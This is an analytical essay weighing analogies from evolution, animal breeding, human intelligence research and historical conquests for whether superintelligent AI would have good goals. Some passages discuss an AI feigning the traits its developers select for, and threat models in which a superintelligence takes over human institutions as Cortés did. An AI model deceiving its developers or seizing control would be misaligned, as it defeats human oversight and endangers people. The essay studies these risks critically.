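In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the evolution analogy should carry no weight. A "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields, while the methods that had kept its goals safe stop working. People who expect one often cite human history, in which abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then much faster.

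Pope attributes the explosion to culture, which let humans pass on some of what they learned. An animal learns throughout its life, but its genes don't record what it learned, so that learning is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, a 20-year generation allows about 1.2 billion of them for each round of genetic selection. Pope estimates that if culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of this learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, not into choosing among millions of short-lived learners, so an AI has no comparable amount of lost learning to recover.

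He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but that gives other carmakers no reason to expect their own cars to explode. He argues that human evolution is likewise no evidence about whether AI will progress suddenly, though he doesn't rule out sudden progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather their own data.

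Pope makes a similar argument about contraception. A brain keeps learning throughout life, and someone born in 1990 learned what to want in a world that already had contraceptives. Pope therefore regards modern and ancestral humans as the products of two different training runs, whereas the pessimist treats humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. He thinks how a person's values develop during their lifetime is a much better guide to AI than evolution is.

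This weakens the analogy but does not fully refute it. Natural selection shaped the brain's reward system, which kept training people in environments where it no longer tracked fitness. Developers could have the same problem if they used a fixed scoring procedure after the world had changed.

Pope's critics mostly doubt that he can dismiss evolution so completely. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that his standard would rule out nearly every argument from a reference class, because past cases usually involve some mechanism that doesn't apply to AI. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls his account of evolutionary history misleading. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, and humpback whales learn songs from one another, so culture alone can't explain why only humans built cities. If the explanation is incomplete,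 Pope can't be sure that the missing factor is absent from AI development. He is still right to ask for a mechanism, because a comparison with evolution fails Bartha's test of prior association without one.

### Did evolution get what it selected for?

The analogy is pessimistic only if humans count as a failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that by evolution's measure humans are a great success, and there are more than eight billion of us. If intelligent species commonly escaped the pressures that produced them and ruined their own reproduction, the fossil record should contain some that died out this way, perhaps along with the ruins of their cities. We have found none. But humans are the only species we know of that has built cities, and our success may not last, since women in more than half of countries now have too few children to replace the population.

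A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* points out that people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could, so whether we are "aligned" with evolution is a matter of interpretation. The commenter would probably call an AI with a similar relationship to its training signal misaligned, but thinks the analogy is a bad way to settle the question. The reply was that evolution could have made people more obsessed with babies and did not, which suggests that such an obsession would have had drawbacks.

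The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI training, argues that if people could move their minds into computers, they would have no reason to keep their DNA, which nobody had heard of until recently. The number of gene copies could then fall to zero while everyone was delighted. The other speaker, Simplicia, answers that developers routinely train systems for very specific tasks and get systems that do them.

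Both points seem right. Simplicia's is about what a system does, and the pessimist's is about what it would do with options it has never had. For example, a dog that has always lived in a flat has had no chance to chase sheep, so its good behaviour so far doesn't show whether it would.

### AI as a domestic animal

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano proposed animal breeding as a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks that if people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the descendants would quite likely have both traits, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly descendants carefully continued the programme, he thinks it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

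The philosopher Luise Müller (not the Müller who wrote with Cannon) argues in *Domesticating Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI agents, like animals, cannot ask whether a moral rule is a good one. A guide dog still works safely in a crowded street because people have bred and trained it to follow rules it doesn't understand. Müller thinks AI agents could acquire this kind of "moral competence". A person would remain responsible for each agent, as an owner is responsible for a dog that bites, and society could ban agents that nobody can keep safely.

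Her proposal suits care robots and hiring software better than a superintelligence. She uses a definition of domestication in which humans have significant control over the animals' reproduction and care. An AI that could copy itself or design its own successor would end that control, and a superintelligence would also understand its restraints better than its owners did.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a personal answer to the argument from breeding. Dog breeders start with a known kind of animal that varies in fairly predictable ways, and they can change it only slightly in each generation. An AI has no such familiar core, and people understand little of what goes on inside it. Developers choose the systems that do well on their tests, and anything the tests don't measure is free to vary.

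The writer's main example is the tiger. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so an orange tiger is well hidden from the animals it hunts. People can see the colour easily, but this made no difference to whether the tiger ate. The writer says the result "squirted sideways" in a direction that was not under selection. Intelligent breeders have had similar surprises, even with clear targets and a familiar animal. Breeding bulldogs and pugs for flat faces also left them struggling to breathe.

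A critic who also fears superintelligence objected that this was another counting argument. The critic argued that training favours simple solutions, so safety depends on whether the simplest solution is safe. The critic added that developers can specify billions of examples of what they want, which gives them far finer control than breeders, who could never breed a dog to speak perfect English. The writer accepted that training favours simplicity and that this gives a little hope, but held that developers still don't know which examples to choose and that developers have the burden of proof.

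Belyaev's foxes support the MIRI writer on one point, because their ancestors had lived on farms for decades, so the breeding did not start from nothing. However, selecting for good behaviour in a language model does not start from nothing either. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of human writing, so the familiar core might be something like a human author. The experiments on trained models are better evidence of how far this helps than the foxes are.

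Breeding has a more serious weakness as a model for very capable AI. A fox does not know it is being tested when someone offers it food, and it cannot pretend to be tame so that the team will breed from it. An AI that understood its situation could pretend to have the traits its developers were selecting for. Breeders have never had to select among animals that knew the selection criteria, so their success is little evidence that selection would work on such an AI.

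### Selection for intelligence itself

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that competition among self-improving minds pushes them towards one goal, more intelligence. Both sides discussed so far have instead assumed that selection could push a mind towards many different goals. The essay follows the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that under selection, agents come to want the usual instrumental goals for their own sake.

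The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and denies only that open-ended competition is likely to produce one. A maximiser would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed radically. It would also have to refuse changes to itself that made it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that pursued power directly. These demands would put it at a disadvantage, so it should eventually lose.

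The essay uses humans as its evidence. Evolution gave our ancestors urges to explore the next valley and to gain status. As people became more capable, they directed these urges at things their ancestors could not have imagined. They mapped the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and some ruined their lives over chess. The essay concludes that a superintelligence with a crude, fixed goal would be contradictory.

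How much the cost matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose that a rival doubles its resources t times while a paperclip maximiser grows at a rate lower by a fraction ε. The maximiser's resources, as a share of its rival's, are then

2^(−εt)

Suppose a maximiser and its rival start with equal resources, but the maximiser's growth rate is 1 per cent lower, a figure invented for illustration. After the rival's resources have doubled 30 times, growing about a billionfold, the maximiser still has 81 per cent as much. After 1,000 doublings it has about a thousandth as much. A small handicap therefore makes a large difference only over a very long race, and a maximiser with a head start might win before its slower growth mattered.

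*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats an early victory of this kind as the strongest objection. It replies that even an AI with no rivals left must repair itself, police its own descendants and watch for threats it can't foresee, all of which take intelligence. That is true, but it shows only that the winner would need intelligence as a means. Häggström's paperclip maximiser would make itself cleverer in order to make more paperclips, and would guard its goal while doing so. The essay admits that an agent can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, and says it would count against its view if self-modifying systems turned out to keep arbitrary goals from drifting.

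One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence at all. Ants thrive by being closely adapted to their surroundings, and if simple programs could copy themselves using almost no resources, competition might favour huge numbers of them over a few very clever agents. Another participant replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future and would lose if they were.

If the essay is right, the likelihood version of the orthogonality thesis is false for minds that have been through enough competition, because we could infer a good deal about their goals from their intelligence. The possibility version would not be affected. People would gain little from this, since a mind that valued intelligence above everything could want our land and energy as much as a paperclip maximiser would. According to the essay, a real superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether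 we survive".

### Selection for usefulness

Francis Heylighen is far more optimistic. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that living things compete for resources because natural selection eliminated those that didn't. Developers and customers, by contrast, keep the AI systems that are useful, and in his view this selection makes the systems eager to please, with no drive to survive or dominate. He notes that if a data centre lost power, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore it.

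Pessimists can answer that instrumental convergence needs no such drive. Heylighen's reply relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of an action's many possible consequences are relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, and the real world has far more possibilities. Animals cope because evolution gave them many rough and partly conflicting values that direct their attention, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which often signal poison. Language models cope by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Heylighen thinks that an AI with a single overriding goal would lose the guidance of these values and be unable to work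 out which possibilities are relevant.

His own example of chess counts against the last step. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since 1997, and their only goal is to win. They don't need to examine 10⁸⁸ sequences because they can quickly estimate which positions are promising. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips could presumably learn what tends to matter for paperclips in the same way. The frame problem therefore doesn't rule out an AI with a single goal, even though no AI could examine every possibility.

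*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is therefore a weak argument against the possibility version, but a better one against the likelihood version for systems that learn from human writing, which may pick up knowledge and values together. Among the arguments from selection, it also predicts the goals that would be best for people, though with some large exceptions. Heylighen says that flattering chatbots have encouraged users in delusions and even suicide, and that a user may want help with blackmail. A system can be useful to a customer without being good for people, so he wants developers to add safeguards and train models on moral principles.

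### Neither independent nor locked together

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, takes a position between orthogonality and convergence in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She rejects the strictest kind of convergence, to a single point, which she calls diagonality. She also rejects Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that an odd goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. Taylor reads this as a claim about the length of programs:

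K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program that would do the job and c is a constant. If the formula held, one could attach any goal to any intelligence at the cost of describing the goal. Taylor thinks some pairings are shorter than this because the goal can reuse parts of the mind. A mind that already thinks in algebra, for instance, could hold algebraic goals cheaply. Shorter programs are in a sense more natural, so some combinations of intelligence and goals should be likelier than others.

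Taylor's most intuitive argument concerns ontology, her term for an agent's picture of what exists. People state their goals in terms of this picture, and intelligent agents revise it. Someone who wants above all to save his soul, and then stops believing in souls, has to adopt a new goal or reinterpret the old one. Taylor thinks paperclips are most natural as a goal at around human intelligence, and would become an awkward category for a mind that thought in terms of a deeper physics. She knows of no satisfactory way to translate old goals into a new picture, and says she would change her mind if someone found one.

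Many goals seem to survive such changes. Learning that salt is sodium chloride did not change anyone's appetite for it. The argument from ontology is most convincing for goals that depend on a mistake, and the goal of making paperclips does not depend on one.

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are harder to separate than they look. Imagine a woman who thinks the chance of rain is 25 per cent. An umbrella is worth 8 to her if it rains, and carrying it for nothing costs her 2. Her expected gain from taking it is

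0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5

Her neighbour thinks the chance of rain is 40 per cent but minds getting wet only half as much:

0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4

Both take the umbrella. They would also make the same choice in every other case if the neighbour cared half as much about everything that happens in the rain, because the difference in values would exactly cancel the difference in beliefs. Their behaviour alone therefore can't show who has which beliefs and values. Since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, Taylor doubts that values can be wholly independent of it. She considers this weaker than her argument that unintelligent agents have inconsistent preferences, while highly intelligent ones tend towards consistency because others could otherwise exploit them.

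These arguments count against Arbital's strong form and the likelihood version. Taylor says they might also cast doubt on the possibility version, but in the comments she grants that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent. She suspects the truth is "nearly" diagonal, but admits it's unclear what "nearly" means. One commenter guessed an angle of 60 degrees rather than 3.

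Taylor doesn't expect any of this to make a superintelligence good. She thinks it is probably impossible to give one current human values, because those values belong to a human picture of the world that it would leave behind. Another commenter replied that aligning AI matters as much as ever, as long as superintelligences could end up with different values and only some would be acceptable to us. Taylor disagreed because she thought people would have less influence over the outcome than the commenter supposed. She would rather people think about modest increases in intelligence, where they can still tell what they want.

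## Clever people and good people

Comparing people with one another is a more direct way to look for a link between intelligence and good goals. Psychologists have measured the intelligence of many people, and for some of them there is also evidence of how they treat others. If cleverer people are usually better people, an optimist can hope that the trend would continue in machines.

### Education as moral improvement

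In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, accepts the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis but rejects what he calls its practical version, which is close to the likelihood version. Anyone who believes the practical version, he says, can't regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". On that view, education makes people better at getting what they want, so you should welcome it for people who share your values and prefer everyone else to stay ignorant. Aaronson thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, for example by helping to end slavery, and he concludes that the practical version is false.

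Aaronson calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", meaning that intelligence and goals point in somewhat different directions but not at right angles. He grants that some people with IQs of 180 have mastered science and philosophy and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. Pessimists expect a paperclip maximiser to master human moral philosophy in order to deceive us, without ever using it to question its goal of making paperclips. Aaronson calls this possible but not trivial.

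The weak point is the step from people to minds in general. Joshua Zelinsky, a commenter on the post, suggested that typical human brains may be set up so that learning moves people towards values we consider good. That might not be true of other minds, so someone can believe in educating children while doubting that education would improve a paperclip maximiser. Aaronson conceded to another commenter that a believer in the thesis could still favour education after asking what the pupils want. He asks this question himself in extreme cases, and says the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who passed nuclear technology to other countries, had never learned to build the bomb.

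Educated Nazis are the obvious counterexample. Aaronson answers that the Nazis with PhDs were mostly "mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions, and says Martin Heidegger was the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. He also calls the Second World War a huge test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the Allies won partly because the more moral side attracted the cleverer people.

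This list of exceptions is too short. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, campaigned for a "German physics" free of Jewish influence. Eight of the 15 officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Lenard was certainly resentful, but in that case his politics came from resentment rather than a lack of talent.

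The war is a poor test for other reasons. Many of the scientists who helped the Allies had fled because they or their families were Jewish, which shows that clever people leave a country when their lives are in danger there. Another commenter pointed out that the Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany, for a dictator who had purged his own intellectuals.

A reader listed brilliant scientists who had done terrible things, including Fritz Haber, the chemist behind Germany's poison gas in the First World War. Aaronson replied that, in his experience, kindliness has "no correlation whatsoever" with education or intelligence, but the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations does correlate with them. This concedes a good deal to the orthogonality thesis, because kindliness is closer to a final goal, while the other quality sounds more like a skill, and someone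 can be good at working out what is right without wanting to do it.

### The Nuremberg scores

In 1945, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, an intelligence test. The Vintage News (2016) lists the scores of 21 defendants, which average 128. The test's highest band, "very superior", began at 128, and about 2.2 per cent of people reached it. Hjalmar Schacht, who had run Germany's central bank, scored 143, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141. Famous Trials, a website on legal history, lists a score of 138 for Karl Dönitz, the admiral who succeeded Hitler. Julius Streicher, who published an anti-Jewish newspaper, had the lowest score, 106.

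The scores are rough. A translated test may be easier or harder than the original, and the scoring adjusted for age, which raised the scores of older men such as Schacht, who was 68. According to The Paris Review, Gilbert had trained as a social psychologist and had little experience with diagnostic testing. But even if every score were ten points too high, most of the defendants would still be well above average.

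Selection is a bigger problem, because these men had risen to run ministries and armies, which takes ability under any government. Gilbert himself concluded little more than that successful people in any field, including crime, tend to be intelligent. Testing whether intelligence made people more or less likely to become Nazi leaders would also require scores for comparable people who refused.

Grouping the scores by verdict shows how easily such a small sample can mislead.

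| Outcome of the trial | Defendants | Average score | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquitted | 3 | 136 | Schacht 143, Fritzsche 130 |
| Imprisoned | 7 | 128 | Dönitz 138, Hess 120 |
| Sentenced to death | 11 | 126 | Seyss-Inquart 141, Streicher 106 |

Three acquittals are far too few to support an optimist's claim that the cleverer defendants were less guilty, and a clever man may simply defend himself better in court.

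The scores show that people can combine high intelligence with a willingness to organise or serve mass murder. This supports the possibility version of the thesis up to an IQ of about 140, but doesn't show how often the combination occurs.

### Cooperation for money

The best experimental evidence that cleverer people behave better comes from games played for money. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had pairs of people play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. In a single round, defecting therefore paid more whatever the partner did. But after each round a computer continued the match with a probability of 0.75, so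 matches lasted four rounds on average and a player who defected could expect retaliation.

The researchers first gave 130 students at the University of Warwick a Raven test, which involves completing visual patterns. They then split the students at the median score and brought each half back to play among themselves, with a new partner for every match. They didn't tell the students how the groups were chosen, and hardly anyone guessed. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. The higher scorers' cooperation rate then climbed to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the lower scorers' rate stayed at about 40 per cent.

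This large gap disappears under several conditions. The two groups did not differ in the opening rounds. When the researchers reduced the probability of another round to 0.5, both groups cooperated at similarly low rates, except in one unusual session in which cooperation among the higher scorers rose sharply. The groups also differed little in "stag hunt", a game in which both players earn most by cooperating and neither can gain by betraying a cooperative partner.

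A selfish player's arithmetic accounts for much of this. Suppose the player is choosing between always defecting and cooperating conditionally, which means cooperating until the partner defects and defecting from then on. Over an average match of four rounds, the player would earn:

| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate conditionally | 4 × 48 = 192 | 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 |
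| Always defect | 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 | 4 × 25 = 100 |

Conditional cooperation earns 67 more with a partner who is also a conditional cooperator and 13 less with the other kind. It therefore earns more on average if the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is above 13/80, or about 16 per cent. When the probability of another round is 0.5, a match lasts only two rounds on average. The possible gain falls to 21 while the possible loss stays at 13, so the required chance rises to 13/34, or about 38 per cent. Cooperation is then riskier and clever players stop cooperating, based on a calculation that leaves out their partner's welfare.

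In the last five matches, about 44 per cent of the lower scorers always defected, which earned them roughly 29 units a round, when conditional cooperation would have earned 36. They were also more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which someone knows a rule but fails to apply it. Both groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, so the higher scorers seem to have been better at making money rather than kinder.

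Self-interest may not explain everything that clever players do. An earlier study by Stephen Burks and his colleagues used a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who may send some back. The pairs played only once, so a selfish second player would return nothing, and a selfish first player who expected this would send nothing. Yet people with higher IQs sent more. As second players, they also returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones. This looks like a desire for fairness, and is better evidence for the optimist than behavior in the prisoner's dilemma, although a desire for fairness includes a desire to punish people.

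Two later experiments bear on how a cleverer party treats a less clever one. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared groups sorted by intelligence with mixed groups, among 214 participants in Heidelberg. The lower scorers cooperated more and earned more in mixed groups, apparently because they learned from the higher scorers. The higher scorers earned slightly less than they did among themselves, and they were slower to resume cooperating after a partner had defected.

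The players in Heidelberg didn't know their partners' scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that disclosing the players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because cleverer players had less trust in less able partners. In one version of a game where the two players preferred different outcomes, the cleverer players tried to force the outcome they preferred. A superintelligent AI would presumably know that it was the cleverer party, and it might have nothing to fear from our retaliation. The conditions that made cooperation worthwhile in Warwick would then be missing.

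### Cleverness and callousness

Psychopathy is a more direct measure of indifference to others. Psychologists often divide it into two factors, one covering coldness and manipulation and the other impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Research does not support the film stereotype of the brilliant psychopath.

Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, combined 143 studies of how intelligence relates to narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Overall, none of the three traits was meaningfully related to intelligence, though more intelligent people scored slightly lower on the second factor of psychopathy. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, also found only a small association. *Hannibal Lecter*, a Mètode article on psychopaths in popular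 culture, overstates Michels's result when it reports that both reviews found psychopathic people to be less intelligent.

An association this weak hardly helps to predict how an individual will behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy is −0.1. About 46 per cent of people with an IQ of 115 would then be more psychopathic than average, compared with 50 per cent of the whole population. The type of psychopathy also matters. Impulsiveness is partly a failure of planning, so one would expect good planners to be less impulsive whatever they wanted. Coldness is closer to a final goal, and there the studies give optimists little support. For this one trait, the likelihood version seems to be roughly true of people, which fits Aaronson's impression of kindliness.

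These reviews may still miss some clever psychopaths, because researchers often study psychopathy in prisons, and a clever psychopath may be less likely to end up in one.

### Would a very intelligent mind discover morality?

Perhaps intelligence and goodness become strongly linked only at levels of intelligence no human has reached. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) gives a reason to think so in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. The argument starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism is true, a mind vastly more intelligent than ours would discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Being rational, it would then pursue pleasure.

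The author thinks realism about 85 per cent likely and the orthogonality thesis about 50 per cent likely. The argument requires realism to be true, the mind to discover the moral facts and the mind to act on them. For the whole argument to have a 50 per cent chance of success, the last two steps would each need a probability of about 77 per cent, if they were equally likely, since

0.85 × 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.5

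The case that an AI would discover moral truths is that any AI able to take over the world would have to be good at reasoning in general. It would know calculus and understand why there can't be a married bachelor. Bentham's Bulldog asks why an AI that can grasp abstract truths like these couldn't grasp moral ones too. We don't expect a superintelligence to reject evolution, even though we can imagine a genius who does.

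Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who is himself a moral realist, disagreed in the comments. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which includes weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to what matters. People use "intelligence" to mean roughly the first alone. He compares the space of beliefs to a spider's web with many clusters, each a coherent set of views. Reasoning moves a mind along a strand towards greater coherence, but nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the false ones, so a mind that starts in the wrong place may never reach the moral truth. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning does more than make existing beliefs coherent, and can let someone grasp a deep truth for the first time.

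Chappell has the stronger argument in this exchange, because practical failure exposes many kinds of error but not moral error. An engineer with false beliefs about steel will see a bridge collapse, but an AI that wrongly believed paperclips were the supreme good would still have working factories. Although it would need to know people's moral beliefs to manipulate them, it wouldn't need to share those beliefs, just as a historian can know what the Aztecs believed about the sun without believing it.

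Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bentham's Bulldog expects a fully rational mind to lose this indifference. But another commenter pointed out that the man makes no factual mistake, since he knows how much Tuesday's pain will hurt and that Tuesday is only a name. He therefore has no error that more intelligence would correct. If "fully rational" includes caring about the right things, then assuming that a superintelligence would be fully rational begs the question.

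### Would it act on what it discovered?

Suppose that the mind does discover the moral facts. On Hume's view of motivation, it could know them all and still not care.

Realists can answer that recognising a reason motivates us. If a man agrees that he has every reason to take his hand off a hot stove but feels no inclination to do so, we doubt that he has understood what he said. On this view, a moral fact is partly a fact about what to do, so an agent wholly unmoved by it would not have grasped it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people have overcome some of their evolved instincts by reflecting on them, and that even a mind with a strong drive to make paperclips would see that pleasure was better once it had felt some.

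Clever psychopaths are a problem for this answer. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even they care about their own suffering, and that it takes a difficult argument of Parfit's to see why one must also care about other people's suffering. Humans who follow the argument may still be too weak-willed to act on it, but a fully rational AI would not be.

Professional ethicists don't seem to act on such arguments much more than anyone else. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60 per cent of ethicists thought it bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet the two groups did not clearly differ in whether they had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal. A realist can call this weakness of will, but we would also expect it if moral beliefs motivated people only modestly.

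The realist's answer also creates a problem for the rest of the argument. If recognising a moral reason only means believing that it exists, a clever mind might well recognise one and still ignore it. If recognition also includes being moved by the reason, nobody can recognise one and remain indifferent to it, but skill at prediction and planning no longer seems enough for recognition. The argument requires a single sense of "recognise" in which intelligence leads to recognition and recognition leads to action, and realism alone doesn't provide one.

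Even if both steps succeeded, people might not be safe, so the argument would probably not give most people the reassurance they hope for. Bentham's Bulldog says that if a superintelligence discovered the correct morality and found that it required killing us, "we should be killed".

### From people to other minds

In the comments on Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky objected that all of its evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and desires and, recently, much of their culture. People who start with this much in common may reach similar values when they reflect. But he thinks there are many "fixpoints of reflection", sets of goals an agent would keep after thinking them over, and that a paperclip maximiser would reach a different one from ours.

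A toy formula makes the objection clearer. Let k be how well an agent treats others, i its intelligence and s the strength of the sympathy it starts with, and suppose that

k = s × i

Suppose kindness depends on both intelligence and sympathy, so that a mind with no sympathy has no kindness however intelligent it becomes. If nearly everyone has plenty of sympathy, a survey of humans will find that kindness rises with intelligence, and researchers may conclude that intelligence produces kindness. The survey could not reveal that sympathy is also needed, because it would include hardly anyone without it. The real relationship between intelligence and kindness is surely messier, and it looks weak among humans, but the same problem would arise with any trait that people share and an AI might lack.

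People also have upbringing and law in common. A clever man with no sympathy has usually had parents who punished him for hurting others, and he can work out that the police may catch him. If clever people commit fewer crimes, this is partly because they see the consequences more clearly. An AI that nobody could punish would not have this reason to behave well.

The range of human intelligence is narrow too. Aaronson predicted that Yudkowsky would call the gap between the mathematician Évariste Galois and the average school bully microscopic compared with the gap between Galois and a superintelligence. Extrapolating so far beyond the evidence is risky even when a trend is strong. Children grow about 6 centimetres a year between the ages of five and ten, but if that trend continued, 50-year-olds would be nearly four metres tall.

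Aaronson answered that his evidence was about humans because the only mind he could introspect on was a human one. He expected superintelligences to resemble GPT, OpenAI's language model, and to learn about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". When a commenter asked why he was so confident, he said that he wasn't, and that his analogies only lowered his estimate of the danger. He has since taken the pessimists more seriously. In a later post titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, he admitted that he had not seen as far ahead as they had, and announced that he would debate the orthogonality thesis with Soares.

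## Stronger and weaker human societies

Some analogies also compare whole societies of unequal power. Pessimists cite conquests in which a stronger society ruined a weaker one. Optimists can reply with Britain's campaign against slavery, in which the stronger party gave up a cruel but profitable practice. Aaronson had the end of slavery in mind when he argued that education improves people's goals.

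### A catalogue of precedents

An essay from January 2026 makes the longest historical case for pessimism. It divides the danger from superintelligence into thirteen kinds, including takeover by a stronger party, hired forces that turn on their employer, and selection for deception. For each kind, the essay outlines the general risk, lists past events that followed a similar pattern, and describes what an AI might do in the same position. Its examples of hired forces include the Praetorian Guard, which once auctioned the Roman throne. The author, who wrote the essay with a lot of help from AI models, aims to show that worries about superintelligence extend patterns people have already seen and shouldn't be dismissed as fantasy.

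The part on takeover relies heavily on examples of conquest. British settlers in Australia took the land of small, scattered Aboriginal communities, a few thousand Normans and their allies won England, and European governments divided Africa among themselves. Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru each overthrew an empire after arriving with a few hundred men. The essay concludes that the stronger party usually decides what happens and the weaker one cannot undo it. It describes Cortés's advantages in information, coordination and willingness to use violence as modest, and argues that a superintelligence would have much larger ones, so it might start with few resources and still steer human institutions wherever it liked.

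One precedent in the catalogue is the Soviet factory that met a target set in tonnes by making a few enormous, useless nails. A commenter traced the story to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. The author, an economist, said he had heard the story many times. Another commenter complained that the essay leaves out successful defences. For example, cancer and parasites have not stopped life from flourishing, and most governments are not run by their own guards. The author agreed that including such cases would have made the essay stronger.

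### How the Spanish took Tenochtitlan

In 1519 the Aztec Empire dominated central Mexico from Tenochtitlan, a city on an island in a lake. According to HistoryNet, Cortés landed at Tabasco that March with 630 Spaniards. They had steel, horses and guns, none of which existed in Mexico. On his way inland he fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs. He entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November.

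The Spaniards had not yet won, although most textbooks end the story there, as the American Historical Association's *some interpretive ideas* points out. The governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to bring Cortés back, and while Cortés was away dealing with him, war broke out in the city. The Spaniards fled on 30 June 1520, and Cortés lost two thirds of his men, some of whom drowned under the weight of the treasure they were carrying.

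National Geographic's *Guns, germs, and horses brought Cortés victory over the mighty Aztec empire* (2016) credits Spanish weapons with deciding the war and claims that one Spaniard might kill dozens or even hundreds of opponents. But the Spaniards had the same kinds of weapons on the night they fled, so weapons alone can't explain why they won a year later.

Several other things had changed by then. Smallpox had reached the city, and National Geographic itself reports that the epidemic kept the Aztecs from finishing off the defeated Spanish army. It also killed the emperor Cuitláhuac within months of his taking power. Most of the Spaniards were immune because they had survived smallpox as children. The Tlaxcalans sheltered Cortés while he regrouped, and more men arrived by sea. On the last day of 1520 he took Texcoco, near the lake. World History Encyclopedia calls the city an invaluable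 base and says the Aztecs had made so many enemies that nobody would join them against the invaders.

The siege of Tenochtitlan lasted from 26 May to 13 August 1521. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives Cortés 900 to 1,300 infantry, 86 to 96 cavalry, 16 guns and 80,000 native allies, against 100,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. On these figures, Spaniards made up less than 2 per cent of the attacking army. The siege killed 450 to 860 Spaniards, about 20,000 of their allies, and perhaps 200,000 Aztecs, half of them civilians. All these numbers are rough. According to Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico*, one of Cortés's soldiers remembered that the city "looked as if it had been ploughed up".

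In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall emphasises disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons. He thinks an expedition that lacked any one of these would probably have failed. Narváez's 1528 expedition to Florida came close to testing this. He led about 300 men with steel, guns and horses but without an ally like Tlaxcala, and only four survived. Even in Mexico the conquest took the rest of the sixteenth century, and the last independent Maya kingdom, in what is now Guatemala, held out until 1697.

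### What carries over to AI

| Factor | In Mexico | For a superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Steel, guns and horses that the Aztecs lacked | It might design better weapons, but people would control the existing ones at first |
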